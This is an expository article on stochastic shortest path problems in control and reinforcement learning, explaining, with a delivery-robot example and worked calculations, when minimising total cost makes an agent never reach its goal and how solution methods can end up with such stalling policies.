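# When minimising cost makes an agent stall: agents that never reach their goal

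## What does it mean to reach a goal at the lowest cost?

A stochastic shortest path problem is the problem of reaching a goal at the lowest expected total cost when actions have uncertain results. It extends the problem of finding the shortest route on a map. For example, a driver who sometimes turns into the wrong street may want the route home that takes the least time on average. The theory developed in control engineering and operations research. It is also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards or costs. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, call it one of the most basic models in reinforcement learning and give car navigation, game playing and drone flying as examples.

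Under this theory, an agent, meaning whatever makes the decisions, can sometimes achieve the lowest total cost by never reaching the goal. The terms needed to explain how this happens mostly follow *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

### States, actions and costs

Suppose a delivery robot is at a depot with one parcel. At each step it can wait, at cost a, or make the delivery, at cost b = 10, which ends the job. We treat the trip as a single step, but where the length of the journey matters, we can replace it with ten moves of cost 1 and keep the same total. The cost a is positive if waiting drains the battery, zero if waiting is free, and negative if the robot earns credit by waiting.

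The robot's situation at a given moment is its state, and here there are two states, "at the depot" and "delivered". In state x the agent picks an action u, incurs a cost g(x,u), and moves to some state y with probability p(y|x,u), the transition probability. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. For the robot they are all 0 or 1, since waiting always leaves it at the depot and the trip always succeeds. On an icy road, the trip might still cost 10 but succeed only nine times in ten, leaving the robot at the depot otherwise.

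Costs can be negative, and a negative cost is a reward. Much of the literature on learning agents frames the problem as maximising rewards instead of minimising costs, as Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) do in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*. Changing the sign of each cost converts one version into the other.

Once the agent enters the goal state, t, it never leaves (p(t|t,u) = 1) and incurs no further cost (g(t,u) = 0), so the task is over for all practical purposes. An episode is one run from a starting state to the goal. Its length isn't fixed beforehand but depends on the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues mention that the agent might never reach the goal, in which case the episode has no end.

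A policy is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, to take in each state. Its cost-to-go from a state is the expected total cost from that state onward. For a policy μ that picks one action per state, this is

J_μ(x) = lim E[ g(x₀, μ(x₀)) + g(x₁, μ(x₁)) + … + g(x_N, μ(x_N)) ], with x₀ = x and N growing without bound,

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. If waiting costs 1, the policy "deliver" has a cost-to-go of 10 from the depot, and the policy "always wait" has a cost-to-go of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

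This sum does not discount later costs, so a cost at step 1,000 counts as much as one at step 1. Ho and colleagues point out that such a total needs a final, cost-free state to be well defined. If a policy never finishes, the running total may not have a limit. For example, if an agent's costs alternate between 1 and −1, its running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0. In such cases, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) takes the higher value, whereas Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had taken the lower. The choice is a convention, and it makes no difference to any policy that is sure to end.

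### Proper and improper policies

A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. For the robot, "deliver" is proper and "always wait" is improper.

In larger problems, a diagram makes it easier to tell whether a policy is proper. Each state is a point, and each move that has a positive probability under the policy is an arrow. The policy is proper exactly when every state has a path of arrows to the goal. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with a goal t and two other states, A and B. From A the agent can go to t at a cost of −1, or to B at no cost. From B it can only return to A, also at no cost. So there are two policies, one for each move at A.

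| Choice at A | Arrows | Path to t from A? | Path to t from B? | Kind | Cost-to-go from A and from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to t | A → t, B → A | Yes | Yes, through A | Proper | −1 |
| Go to B | A → B, B → A | No | No | Improper | 0 |

If a policy gives every state a path to the goal, the agent is certain to arrive eventually, even though chance may push it off the path. Suppose the move from A to t works only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent at A. The probability that the agent is still at A after k attempts is 0.9 to the power k, which shrinks towards zero. Bertsekas and Yu build the general argument into their definition. With n states besides the goal, let ρ be the probability of not having arrived after n moves from the worst starting state. If every state has a path, ρ is below 1. The probability of not having arrived is then at most ρ after n moves, at most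 ρ² after 2n moves, and so on towards zero. An agent that starts in a state with no path never arrives. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, so it makes every policy improper, however small the chance of falling into it.

The test does not involve costs. The improper policy in the table has a cost-to-go of 0, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an improper policy may have a finite cost from every state, so checking whether an agent's total cost stays bounded does not show whether it will reach the goal.

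A proper policy can also be slow. Suppose that at every step the robot waits with probability 0.99 and delivers with probability 0.01. This policy is proper because the depot has an arrow to the goal, but the robot waits 99 times on average before it sets off. At a waiting cost of 1, its cost-to-go is 99 + 10 = 109. Researchers who care about speed measure it separately. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Sparse Adversarial Costs* (2025), which studies learning when an adversary sets the costs, calls the policy with the smallest expected number of steps from the worst starting state the "fast policy". The fast policy need not have the lowest cost.

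The definition also varies a little between fields. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026), a robotics paper, requires only that the robot be certain to reach the goal from its starting state. The requirement above, which the theorems use, covers every state, so a policy can count as improper because of a state the robot would never visit.

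The optimal cost J* is the lowest cost-to-go over all policies. The best finishing cost, which Bertsekas and Yu write as Ĵ, is the lowest over proper policies only, so it is never below J*. Requiring the agent to reach the goal adds no cost when the two are equal, but when Ĵ is higher, the agent can lower its cost by not arriving.

### The Bellman equation

Comparing policies one at a time soon becomes hopeless. With twenty states and three actions in each there are already about 3.5 billion policies that pick one action per state. The standard shortcut, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is an equation that relates the cost of each state to the costs of the states that may follow it:

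J(x) = min over u of [ g(x,u) + Σ p(y|x,u) J(y) ], with J(t) = 0.

Here J(x) is the cost of starting from state x and acting as well as possible, and g(x,u) is the immediate cost of taking action u in that state. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states y and weights each future cost J(y) by p(y|x,u), the probability of landing in y, which gives the average future cost. "Min over u" means choosing the action that minimises the immediate cost plus the average future cost. At the goal, the remaining cost is zero.

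Sladký (1968), in *O Eatonově-Zadehově metodě* ("On the Eaton–Zadeh method"), solved several small problems on an LGP-21 computer. The simplest has an end state and two others. In state 1, the agent can choose between two actions. One costs 30, and the agent then stays in state 1 with probability 0.5, moves to state 2 with probability 0.4 and finishes with probability 0.1. The other costs 10, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. State 2 has a single action, which costs 1, and the agent then moves to state 1 with probability 0.5, stays in state 2 with probability 0.4 and finishes with probability 0.1. Sladký's solution is J(1) = 51.54 and J(2) = 44.62. Substituting these values into the right-hand side of the equation for state 1 gives 10 + 0.2 × 51.54 + 0.7 × 44.62 = 51.54 for the action that costs 10, and about 73.6 for the one that costs 30. The smaller result matches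 J(1), so the agent chooses the action that costs 10.

For the delivery robot the equation shrinks to one line:

J(depot) = min{ a + J(depot), 10 }.

The first entry is the cost of waiting one step and then facing the same choice again, and the second is the cost of delivering. Apart from the parcel, this is a textbook example from Bertsekas and Yu, and it also appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17*. If a = 1, the only solution is J(depot) = 10, because no number equals itself plus one. A computer can find it by value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. A guess of 0 becomes 1, then 2, then 3, and settles at 10 after ten rounds. This does not always work. The cost of going on for ever determines how many solutions the equation has and whether a computer will find the right one.

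### From pursuit to shortest paths

The problem began in 1962, when Eaton and Zadeh asked how a pursuer should move to intercept, in the shortest expected time, a target that wanders at random among a finite number of positions. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in a survey of earlier work, explain that Eaton and Zadeh treated the positions of the pursuer and the target together as a single state. The pursuer then has a fixed goal, capture, even though the target moves, and time is a cost of 1 per step. Eaton and Zadeh also introduced the notion of a proper policy.

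Later authors gave the problem new names. Derman called it the first passage problem, and Whittle treated related questions as transient programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis chose "stochastic shortest path", which became the standard name, in a paper that circulated as an MIT report in 1988 and appeared in a journal in 1991. They said they felt "only slightly guilty" about adding a fourth name.

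The assumptions changed along with the name. Eaton and Zadeh had assumed a positive expected cost in every state except the destination, so a pursuit that never ended always had infinite expected cost. Sladký went further and allowed only controls that reach the end state with probability 1, which rules out stalling. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis wanted to allow negative costs because the theory of ordinary shortest paths already allowed negative lengths. Instead of requiring positive costs, they assumed that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. These two assumptions are still standard. Ho and colleagues adopt them, as does the 2026 robotics paper on risk-aware motion planning. They are mathematically convenient, but they exclude the case in which never finishing is optimal. Bertsekas and Yu later dropped the second assumption to study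 that case.

### What the objective leaves out

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) uses two examples to distinguish reachability problems, which concern only the probability of reaching the goal, from stochastic shortest path problems, which also take cost into account. In one example, the best available action reaches the goal with probability 3/4 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The answer to the reachability problem is 3/4, but the stochastic shortest path problem is not well posed because there is no proper policy, meaning one that is certain to reach the goal. In the other example, the agent can take a direct move or a long detour, and both are certain to reach the goal. They are equally good for reachability, but the direct move is better if each step has a cost of 1.

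The delivery robot's designer wants the parcel to arrive, preferably at low cost, but the objective includes only the cost. In the objective, the goal t is only a state where costs stop, so the robot has a reason to go there only if staying away costs more. If waiting costs 1 a step, the total cost of waiting for ever grows without limit, so the robot delivers. If waiting is free, "always wait" costs 0 and delivery costs 10, so the parcel stays at the depot. More generally, Bertsekas and Yu say in their abstract that an improper policy may be optimal, and better than every proper one. A robot that follows such a policy has correctly minimised the quantity its designer wrote down.

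## When does minimising cost make never finishing the best policy?

Never finishing is the best policy when staying away from the goal for ever has a lower total cost than going there. An agent that stays away keeps taking steps for ever, so its total cost depends mainly on whether the average cost per step is positive, zero or negative. If it is positive, the total is infinite and the agent does better to finish. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis built their theory on this case.

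### The classical conditions

The classical conditions are the two assumptions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis: a proper policy exists, and every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. If each state has only finitely many actions, they have three consequences:

- The Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and that solution is J*.
- A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action that attains the minimum in the equation.
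- At least one optimal policy exists, and every policy that is optimal from all states is proper.

So an agent that minimises cost under these conditions is sure to arrive. Some steps may still earn a credit along the way.

It is easy to check whether a proper policy exists. Guillot and Stauffer (2017) point out in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* that choosing among the actions with equal probability is a proper policy whenever every state has some path to the goal.

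The proof of the main result is short when the number of actions is finite. The version in the lecture notes *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2009) begins with a test for properness. Take a policy μ, and suppose there are finite numbers J(x), one per state, such that J(x) is never less than the cost of one step under μ plus the average of J at the next state. Applying this inequality k times gives

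J(x) ≥ E[ cost of the first k steps under μ ] + E[ J(x_k) ].

The last term is an average of finitely many finite numbers, so it stays bounded. The cost of the first k steps therefore cannot grow without limit from any state. We assumed that under any improper policy this cost grows without limit from some state, so μ must be proper.

Let J be a solution of the Bellman equation, and let μ pick a minimising action in every state. The inequality holds with equality, so μ is proper. J is the cost-to-go of μ, because after enough steps the agent is almost certainly at the goal, where J is zero, leaving only the costs of the steps. Suppose J′ is another solution, with minimising policy μ′. Following μ′ for k steps and incurring J afterwards has a total cost of at least J, because J takes the minimum at each step. As k grows, this total approaches J′, so J ≤ J′. Exchanging the two solutions in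 this argument gives J′ ≤ J, so J = J′.

We can show that the Bellman equation has a solution by starting with any proper policy and repeatedly improving it. At each step, we choose in every state an action that minimises the immediate cost plus the old policy's cost-to-go from the next state. The new policy passes the test for properness and costs no more than the old one. Because there are finitely many policies, the improvements eventually stop, and the final policy's cost-to-go solves the Bellman equation.

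No policy, including one that never finishes, has a lower total cost than this solution. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation k times, starting from zero, gives the lowest expected cost that any agent could incur in k steps, and this cost converges to the solution as k grows.

The argument depends on the assumption of infinite cost. Without it, an improper policy can pass the test for properness. For example, if waiting at the depot has zero cost, J(depot) = 0 satisfies the inequality for "always wait".

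### The delivery robot, case by case

Bertsekas and Yu use the one-state depot problem to show what happens when the classical conditions fail. Waiting costs *a* per step, and delivering has a one-time cost of *b*. The outcome depends on the sign of *a* and, if *a* is zero, on the sign of *b*.

| Waiting cost a | Delivery cost b | Total cost of waiting for ever | Best policy | J* at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
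| Positive | Any | Infinite | Deliver | b |
| Zero | Positive | 0 | Wait for ever | 0 |
| Zero | Zero | 0 | Either | 0 |
| Zero | Negative | 0 | Deliver | b |
| Negative | Any | Minus infinity | Wait for ever | Minus infinity |

If a is positive, however small, delivering is better than waiting for ever. With a = 0.001 and b = 10, the robot could wait 10,000 steps before waiting cost as much as delivering. But the cost of waiting grows without limit, so it would eventually exceed the cost of delivering even if b were a million. The row for positive a is the only one in the table where the classical conditions hold.

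If waiting is free, the robot never delivers when b is positive. When b = 0, delivering and never delivering have the same total cost, so both policies are optimal. When b is negative, meaning that the customer's payment exceeds the cost of the trip, the robot delivers but has no reason to hurry. Delivering at once and delivering after 1,000 free steps have the same total cost, because the sum does not discount later costs.

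If the robot earns a credit of 1 for each step of waiting, waiting forever lowers its total cost without limit, which is better than delivering after any fixed number of steps. If it waits N steps and then delivers at a cost of 10, its total is 10 − N, so it can always do better by delivering later. The same is true of policies that choose at random between waiting and delivering. Delivering with probability 0.01 at each step gives an average of 99 steps of waiting and an expected total of −89, and lowering the probability to 0.001 gives −989.

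### The average cost of staying away

Larger problems give an agent more ways to never finish, but these ways share a structure. If an agent follows a fixed policy and never reaches the goal, then with probability 1 it ends up in a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to each state in the set. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call such a set an ergodic class, and a policy is improper exactly when it has an ergodic class other than the goal.

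The average cost per step in such a set is

ḡ = Σ π(x) g(x, μ(x)),

where π(x) is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in state x. Once the agent is in the set, its expected total cost after N steps is Nḡ plus a remainder that stays within fixed bounds. If ḡ is positive, the total goes to infinity, and if ḡ is negative, it goes to minus infinity. If ḡ is zero, only the bounded remainder is left.

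The sign of ḡ can depend on probabilities as well as costs. Suppose the robot cannot wait at the depot but can go on patrol. It drives to a charging station at a cost of 3, and each step at the station earns a credit of 1. After each step there, it is back at the depot with probability q and otherwise stays at the station. It therefore spends 1/q steps at the station on average.

| q | Average steps at the station | Cost per round | Steps per round | Average cost per step | Total cost of patrolling for ever |
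|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | Infinite |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 1/4 | 4 | −1 | 5 | −1/5 | Minus infinity |

The figure of 2.25 is the sum of the expected costs of successive steps from the depot, which are 3, −1, 1/3, −1/9 and so on. Each is −1/3 times the one before, so the sum is 3/(1 + 1/3) = 2.25. Patrolling for ever is therefore better than delivering if delivery costs 10, but worse if it costs 2. A zero average cost isn't enough to determine the best policy, so we have to compare the total costs of patrolling and delivering.

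The classical conditions fail if the agent can stay for ever in even one set of non-goal states at a zero or negative average cost. A policy that stays in such a set once it is there, and follows some proper policy everywhere else, is improper but does not have infinite cost from any state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use this construction in one of their proofs. The classical conditions therefore hold exactly when every state has a path to the goal and every way of staying away for ever has a positive average cost.

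If some way of avoiding the goal forever has a negative average cost per step, the optimal cost J* is minus infinity from every state that can lead to it. If none has a negative average cost but some have an average of zero, J* is finite, and never finishing may or may not be best.

### Cycles, flows and end components

On an ordinary graph, where each move has only one possible result, an agent that never arrives must end up going round a cycle. Its average cost per step then has the same sign as the length of the cycle. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that their conditions reduce in this case to the familiar requirements that every node has a path to the destination and every cycle that avoids the destination has positive length.

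The theory of ordinary shortest paths can do with less. It allows cycles of length zero and excludes only negative ones, since going round a cycle of length zero never shortens a route. Guillot and Stauffer extend this weaker condition to problems with uncertain results, using what they call a transition cycle. This is a set of weights x(a) ≥ 0, one for each action, such that as much flows into each state as flows out:

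Σ x(a) over the actions available in s = Σ p(s|a) x(a) over all actions, for every state s except the goal.

The cost of the transition cycle is the sum of c(a) x(a), where c(a) is the cost of action a. For the patrol with q = 1/3, driving to the station has weight 1 and charging has weight 3, so the cost is 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. With q = 1/4 the weights are 1 and 4, and the cost is −1. Guillot and Stauffer require that every state has a path to the goal and that no transition cycle has a negative cost. We can check for negative cycles efficiently with linear programming, a method for minimising a sum subject to linear constraints.

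Under these conditions, some proper policy that picks one action per state is at least as good as every other proper policy. The proof represents a policy by the expected number of times the agent takes each action before it arrives. Guillot and Stauffer show that these numbers split into a weighted mixture of proper policies that pick one action per state, plus a transition cycle. For example, a policy that waits with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise delivers will wait 99 times on average, so it splits into "deliver" plus a cycle of 99 waits. If no cycle has a negative cost, removing the cycle cannot raise the total cost, and the remaining mixture costs at least as much as the lowest-cost policy in it.

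This theorem identifies the best policy among those that finish, but it does not establish whether never finishing would cost less. Guillot and Stauffer consider only policies that reach the goal in a finite expected number of steps. For the robot that can wait for free, their optimal cost is therefore 10, even though always waiting costs 0.

In program verification, researchers who use mathematics to analyse programs with random steps call the same structure an end component. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) defines an end component as a set of states, with one or more permitted actions in each, where the permitted actions can take the agent from any state in the set to any other but never out of the set. Whatever policy an agent follows, even one that depends on its whole history, the states and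 actions that recur for ever on an endless run form an end component with probability 1. A problem's end components are therefore the places where an agent could stall.

Baier and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of behaviour when the average cost is zero. If the robot waits for free, every cycle costs zero and the running total never changes. On the patrol with q = 1/3, a round costs 2 if the robot spends one step at the station and −2 if it spends five. The running total then swings without limit in both directions, which Baier and colleagues call gambling.

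An agent that gambles and keeps track of its total can wait until it is ahead before finishing. The robot can patrol until it is 1,000 ahead, then deliver. It reaches that target with probability 1, so it arrives with a total of −990 or lower. It could equally set the target at a million. If the cost of a policy is the expected total on arrival, as Baier and colleagues define it, the best finishing cost is therefore minus infinity.

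But if the cost is the limit of the expected total after N steps, as in the definition of cost-to-go, this scheme gains nothing. At any step, the losses of the robots that have not yet reached their target offset the gains of those that have. The scheme also takes an infinite expected number of steps, so Guillot and Stauffer's definition excludes it. Whether patrolling can produce unlimited savings therefore depends on the definition of total cost.

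Baier and colleagues use their definition to show exactly when the classical conditions fail, assuming that every state can reach the goal. The best finishing cost is finite if and only if no end component allows the running total to fall below every bound with probability 1. If it is finite, the classical conditions hold unless there is an end component in which every cycle costs exactly zero. The simplest example is free waiting at the depot. They credit de Alfaro with an earlier result of this type for costs that are all nonnegative or all nonpositive, but their method works for any mixture of signs. It rearranges the problem to remove the free cycles while preserving the best finishing cost. For the robot, this means deleting the option of waiting.

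### What the agent saves by never finishing

If J* is finite, the difference Ĵ(x) − J*(x) is what an agent in state x saves by being free not to finish. At the depot with free waiting, Ĵ is 10 and J* is 0, so the robot saves 10, the full cost of the delivery. On the patrol with q = 1/3, never finishing costs 2.25, so the saving is 7.75.

The saving from never finishing can differ from state to state, so the same robot with the same objective may finish from one state and abandon the job from another. Suppose the trip from the depot to the customer takes ten moves, each costing 1, and the robot can turn round at any point but can wait for free only at the depot. After three moves, going on to the customer costs 7, while driving back and then waiting for ever costs 3, so the robot saves 4 by turning round. After six moves, going on costs 4 and driving back costs 6, so the robot delivers and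 the saving is zero.

If no step has a negative cost, the average cost over a set of states can be zero only if every step within it costs zero. Never finishing can then cost less than finishing only if the agent can reach states where it can stay forever at zero cost. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) proves a result of this kind for problems with finitely many states. If costs are nonnegative and bounded, the agent can reach the goal at finite cost from every state, and J* is positive everywhere except at the goal, then J* = Ĵ.

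Bertsekas also explains that when some other states do have a J* of zero, J* can be computed by merging all of them with the goal into a single final state. This shows the difficulty with minimising only total cost, which is that staying forever in another state at no cost is as good as reaching the goal.

A similar gap appears in control engineering, where the task is to keep a system stable and the goal is a resting point. In *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017), one example has a quantity x that grows by a factor γ > 1 at each step unless a controller adds a correction u:

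x_{k+1} = γx_k + u_k, with cost u_k² per step.

The objective penalises the correction u but not the size of x. Doing nothing is therefore optimal, with J* = 0, even though x grows without limit. The best policy of the form u = Lx that drives x to zero costs (γ² − 1)x². With γ = 2 and x = 1, this policy applies u = −1.5x, which halves x at each step, and the total cost is 2.25 + 0.5625 + … = 3, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

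If the agent has infinitely many actions to choose from, never finishing can be the only optimal policy even when the gap is zero. In an example from *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, an agent chooses an effort u between 0 and 1 and incurs a cost of u. Any positive effort takes it to the goal, and zero effort leaves it where it is. The agent can finish at a cost as close to zero as it likes, so Ĵ = J* = 0, but only staying for ever costs exactly zero. Bertsekas and Yu show that, with finitely many actions, some proper policy attains Ĵ whenever J* is finite and a proper policy exists. If the gap is zero, that policy is optimal.

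An agent can also postpone finishing endlessly when it has infinitely many actions to choose from. In the blackmailer's problem, which Bertsekas and Yu cite as a classic, a blackmailer demands a sum u of more than 0 and at most 1 in each period, and the payments end with probability u² each time. On average, a constant demand of u brings in a total of 1/u over 1/u² periods. Demanding 0.1 yields 10 over 100 periods, and demanding 0.01 yields 100 over 10,000 periods. The payments eventually end with probability 1 under any constant demand, but a smaller demand always brings in more on average, so no constant demand is best.

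### Why optimal stopping needs a reward

In an optimal stopping problem, an agent watches a changing situation and decides when to stop. In the basic version, the only cost comes from stopping. For example, a traveller needs a ticket whose price each day is 30, 50 or 70 at random, and wants to pay as little as possible. The sensible policy is to wait for a price of 30, but an agent that minimises total cost will never buy, because never buying costs 0.

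The intended problem requires the agent to stop eventually, but the costs do not reflect this. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis therefore add a negative constant to the stopping costs where necessary, to provide "an incentive to stop". If the traveller receives 100 on buying the ticket, the three possible costs become −70, −50 and −30. Every policy that is sure to buy gains exactly 100, so the ranking among these policies does not change. But waiting for the lowest price now costs −70, which is better than the cost of 0 for never buying.

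The reward has to exceed the lowest cost of finishing, which is 30 here. A reward of 40 is enough, since it brings the total cost to −10. With a reward of 20, buying at the lowest price would still leave a net cost of 10, so the traveller would never buy.

Bertsekas and Yu prove more generally that if J* is finite and the best finishing cost is zero or less from every state, then J* = Ĵ, so stalling can't achieve a lower cost than the best finishing policy. Suppose an agent stalls for N steps and then follows the best finishing policy. Finishing adds zero or less to its expected cost, so the total is no higher than the cost of the N steps of stalling alone, for any N.

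One example is a search of several sites for a valuable object. Searching has a cost of zero or more, and stopping either costs nothing or earns a reward. The searcher can stop immediately at any site, so the lowest cost of finishing is never above zero.

A reward for stopping does not restore the classical conditions. They require a policy that never finishes to have infinite total cost, but the traveller who never buys still has a total cost of 0. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis observe that allowing this cost to be finite, a "seemingly small relaxation", invalidates the classical results, including the guarantee that the Bellman equation has only one solution.

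## Can an agent stall even when finishing is optimal?

Whether an agent finishes depends on how it finds its policy as well as on its objective. Computers usually find a policy by solving the Bellman equation. When the equation has several solutions, a computer can find one whose policy keeps the agent waiting forever, even though finishing would cost less.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

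Value iteration starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation until the values stop changing. In each state, the agent then picks an action that attains the minimum in that equation.

Policy iteration starts with a policy instead and improves it step by step, as in the proof that the Bellman equation has a solution, until the policy stops changing.

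Under the classical conditions, value iteration reaches J* from any guess, and policy iteration reaches an optimal policy from any proper one. Bertsekas and Yu use the depot problem to show that both methods can fail when waiting is free. If delivery costs 10, one round of value iteration replaces the guess J with

min(J, 10).

Every number up to 10 solves the equation, so a guess of 0 stays at 0 and a guess of −50 stays at −50, even though no policy can have a negative cost in this problem. A guess of 50 becomes 10 and stays there.

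With a final value of 0, the robot waits, because waiting has a cost of 0 + 0 and delivering has a cost of 10. With a final value of 10, the two actions tie, because waiting now has a cost of 0 + 10. If the program breaks ties in favour of delivery, the parcel arrives.

The result of policy iteration also depends on the starting policy. If it starts with "always wait", the cost-to-go is 0, and delivering doesn't improve on that, so the policy doesn't change. If it starts with "deliver", the cost-to-go is 10. Waiting one step and then delivering also costs 10, so a program that changes its policy only for a strict improvement keeps "deliver".

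### How a solver can hide a flaw in the objective

Under this objective, waiting for ever costs the robot 10 less than delivering, but tests won't reveal the problem if the designer's solver starts from a high guess and breaks ties in favour of delivery. The robot will deliver in every test, so the objective will look sound, but the robot will stall as soon as someone installs a solver that starts from zero.

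Starting from a high guess is also standard advice. Bertsekas and Yu explain that for ordinary shortest paths, a guess above J* is generally preferable because the number of rounds then doesn't depend on the size of the costs. If waiting costs 0.001 and delivery costs 10, value iteration needs 10,000 rounds from a guess of 0 but only one from a guess of 50. The advice is good when every cycle has a positive cost, but when waiting is free, a high guess leads to the best finishing cost Ĵ, and the result doesn't show that J* is lower.

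Bertsekas and Yu prove that, for any problem with a proper policy and a finite J*, value iteration converges to Ĵ if the initial guess is at least Ĵ in every state. A higher guess never gives a lower result, and Ĵ is itself a solution, so a guess that starts at or above Ĵ can't fall below it. After k rounds, the guess is also no higher than the cost of following any given proper policy for k steps plus the original guess for the state reached. As k grows, the agent becomes almost certain to have arrived, so this upper limit approaches the policy's own cost-to-go. Since this holds for every proper policy, the guess converges to Ĵ.

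In some problems no guess leads to J*, because J* doesn't solve the Bellman equation. A smaller version of an example by Bertsekas and Yu shows this. An agent at a fork moves at no cost to state L or state R, each with probability 1/2. A step from L costs 1 and leads to R, and a step from R costs −1 and leads back to L. Each state also has an exit to the goal, at a cost of 3.

Going round for ever is optimal here. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 from L, and between −1 and 0 from R. Taking the higher value in each case gives costs of 1 and 0, so the Bellman equation requires a cost of 1/2 at the fork. But the true cost there is 0, because the 1 on one branch cancels the −1 on the other, making the expected total 0 after every step.

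### Stalling when delivery pays

Now suppose the customer pays 20 for a trip that costs 10, so b = −10. Delivering is the only optimal course, and J* = −10. Value iteration replaces J with min(J, −10), so every J ≤ −10 solves the equation.

| Starting guess | Final value if delivery costs 10 | Robot's choice | Final value if delivery costs −10 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | Tie | −10 | Tie |
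| 0 | 0 | Wait | −10 | Tie |
| −50 | −50 | Wait | −50 | Wait |

With a guess of −50, the robot forgoes a certain gain of 10. Delivering has a value of −10, while waiting appears to have a value of 0 + (−50). The only basis for valuing the depot at −50 now is the assumption that it will have the same value one step later. No policy earns 50, and the robot waits forever at a cost of 0.

Knowing the correct value doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes either. If J = −10, delivering now and waiting for a step both come to −10. A policy that waits at every step therefore attains the minimum every time but never collects the payment. Under the classical conditions, any policy that attains the minimum in every state is optimal. Bertsekas and Yu show that without those conditions, we also have to check that the policy is proper.

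Policy iteration may never converge. From "always wait", which has a cost-to-go of 0, it switches to "deliver", which lowers the cost by 10. Under "deliver", the cost-to-go is −10 and the two actions tie. If it breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it returns to "always wait" and the cycle repeats.

Bertsekas and Yu avoid the oscillation by adding a small cost δ to every step inside the solver and shrinking it towards zero each round. If J* is finite, any positive δ gives every improper policy an infinite cost from some state, which restores the classical conditions. With δ = 0.1, delivering at once has a total cost of −9.9 and delivering one step later −9.8, so the two no longer tie. If there are finitely many actions, the method eventually finds a best finishing policy.

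The method produces "deliver" whether or not finishing is optimal. When delivery costs 10 and waiting is free, waiting is optimal under the original objective, but a designer who looks only at the output won't notice this.

### Finishing policies whose limit never finishes

With infinitely many actions, even this method can lead an agent towards a policy that never finishes. In an example by Bertsekas and Yu, an agent in state 1 chooses an effort u between 0 and 1 and incurs a cost of u. It moves to state 2 with probability √u and otherwise stays where it is. From state 2 it goes to the goal and earns 1. If the agent always chooses the same u, its cost-to-go from state 1 satisfies

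J = u + (1 − √u)J + √u × (−1), which gives J = √u − 1 for any u above 0.

The agent makes 1/√u attempts on average, each costing u, so its expected total cost is √u. It then earns 1.

| Effort u | Chance of leaving at each step | Average steps in state 1 | Total cost of effort | Cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
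| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | Never leaves | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the effort to a hundredth makes the wait ten times as long, but each step costs a hundredth as much, so the total cost of effort falls to a tenth. Every policy with a positive u is proper, and a smaller positive u is always better. As u shrinks, the cost-to-go approaches −1 without reaching it, so J* = Ĵ = −1 and no policy is optimal. The limit of these policies is u = 0, under which the agent never leaves state 1 and never earns the reward of 1. Bertsekas and Yu give the cost of this policy as 1, but it is 0 because every step costs zero when u = 0.

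Adding a cost of δ per step makes the agent's total cost √u + δ/√u − 1 + δ, which is lowest when u = δ. A step cost of 0.01 leads to an effort of 0.01 and an average wait of 10 steps, while a step cost of 0.0001 leads to an effort of 0.0001 and an average wait of 100 steps. As the solver shrinks δ, its policies cost less but take longer. If the program rounds u to four decimal places, an effort of 0.00001 becomes 0, and a policy that costs almost −1 becomes one that costs 0.

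Knowing the exact optimal cost doesn't help the agent. Suppose it assumes a future cost of −1 from both states and picks the best u for the current step. It then minimises u + (1 − √u)(−1) + √u(−1), which equals u − 1, so it chooses u = 0. It faces the same problem in state 1 at the next step, so it chooses 0 again, and so on for ever.

Philosophers have studied the same pattern. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) introduces the term "discontinuity at infinity" for a sequence of choices that converges to a choice worth much less than the values in the sequence would suggest. Plausible principles appear to support each choice in the sequence, so an agent can reason its way towards the limit step by step.

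### Wine that always improves

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which keeps improving for ever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) repeats Pollock's question: "When should we drink it?" The wine will always be better tomorrow, but someone who waits for that reason every day never drinks it.

We can choose values for the wine that match the effort example. Suppose drinking it on day n is worth n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. Again no plan is best, because waiting another day is always better, but the limit of these plans is never drinking the wine, which is worth 0.

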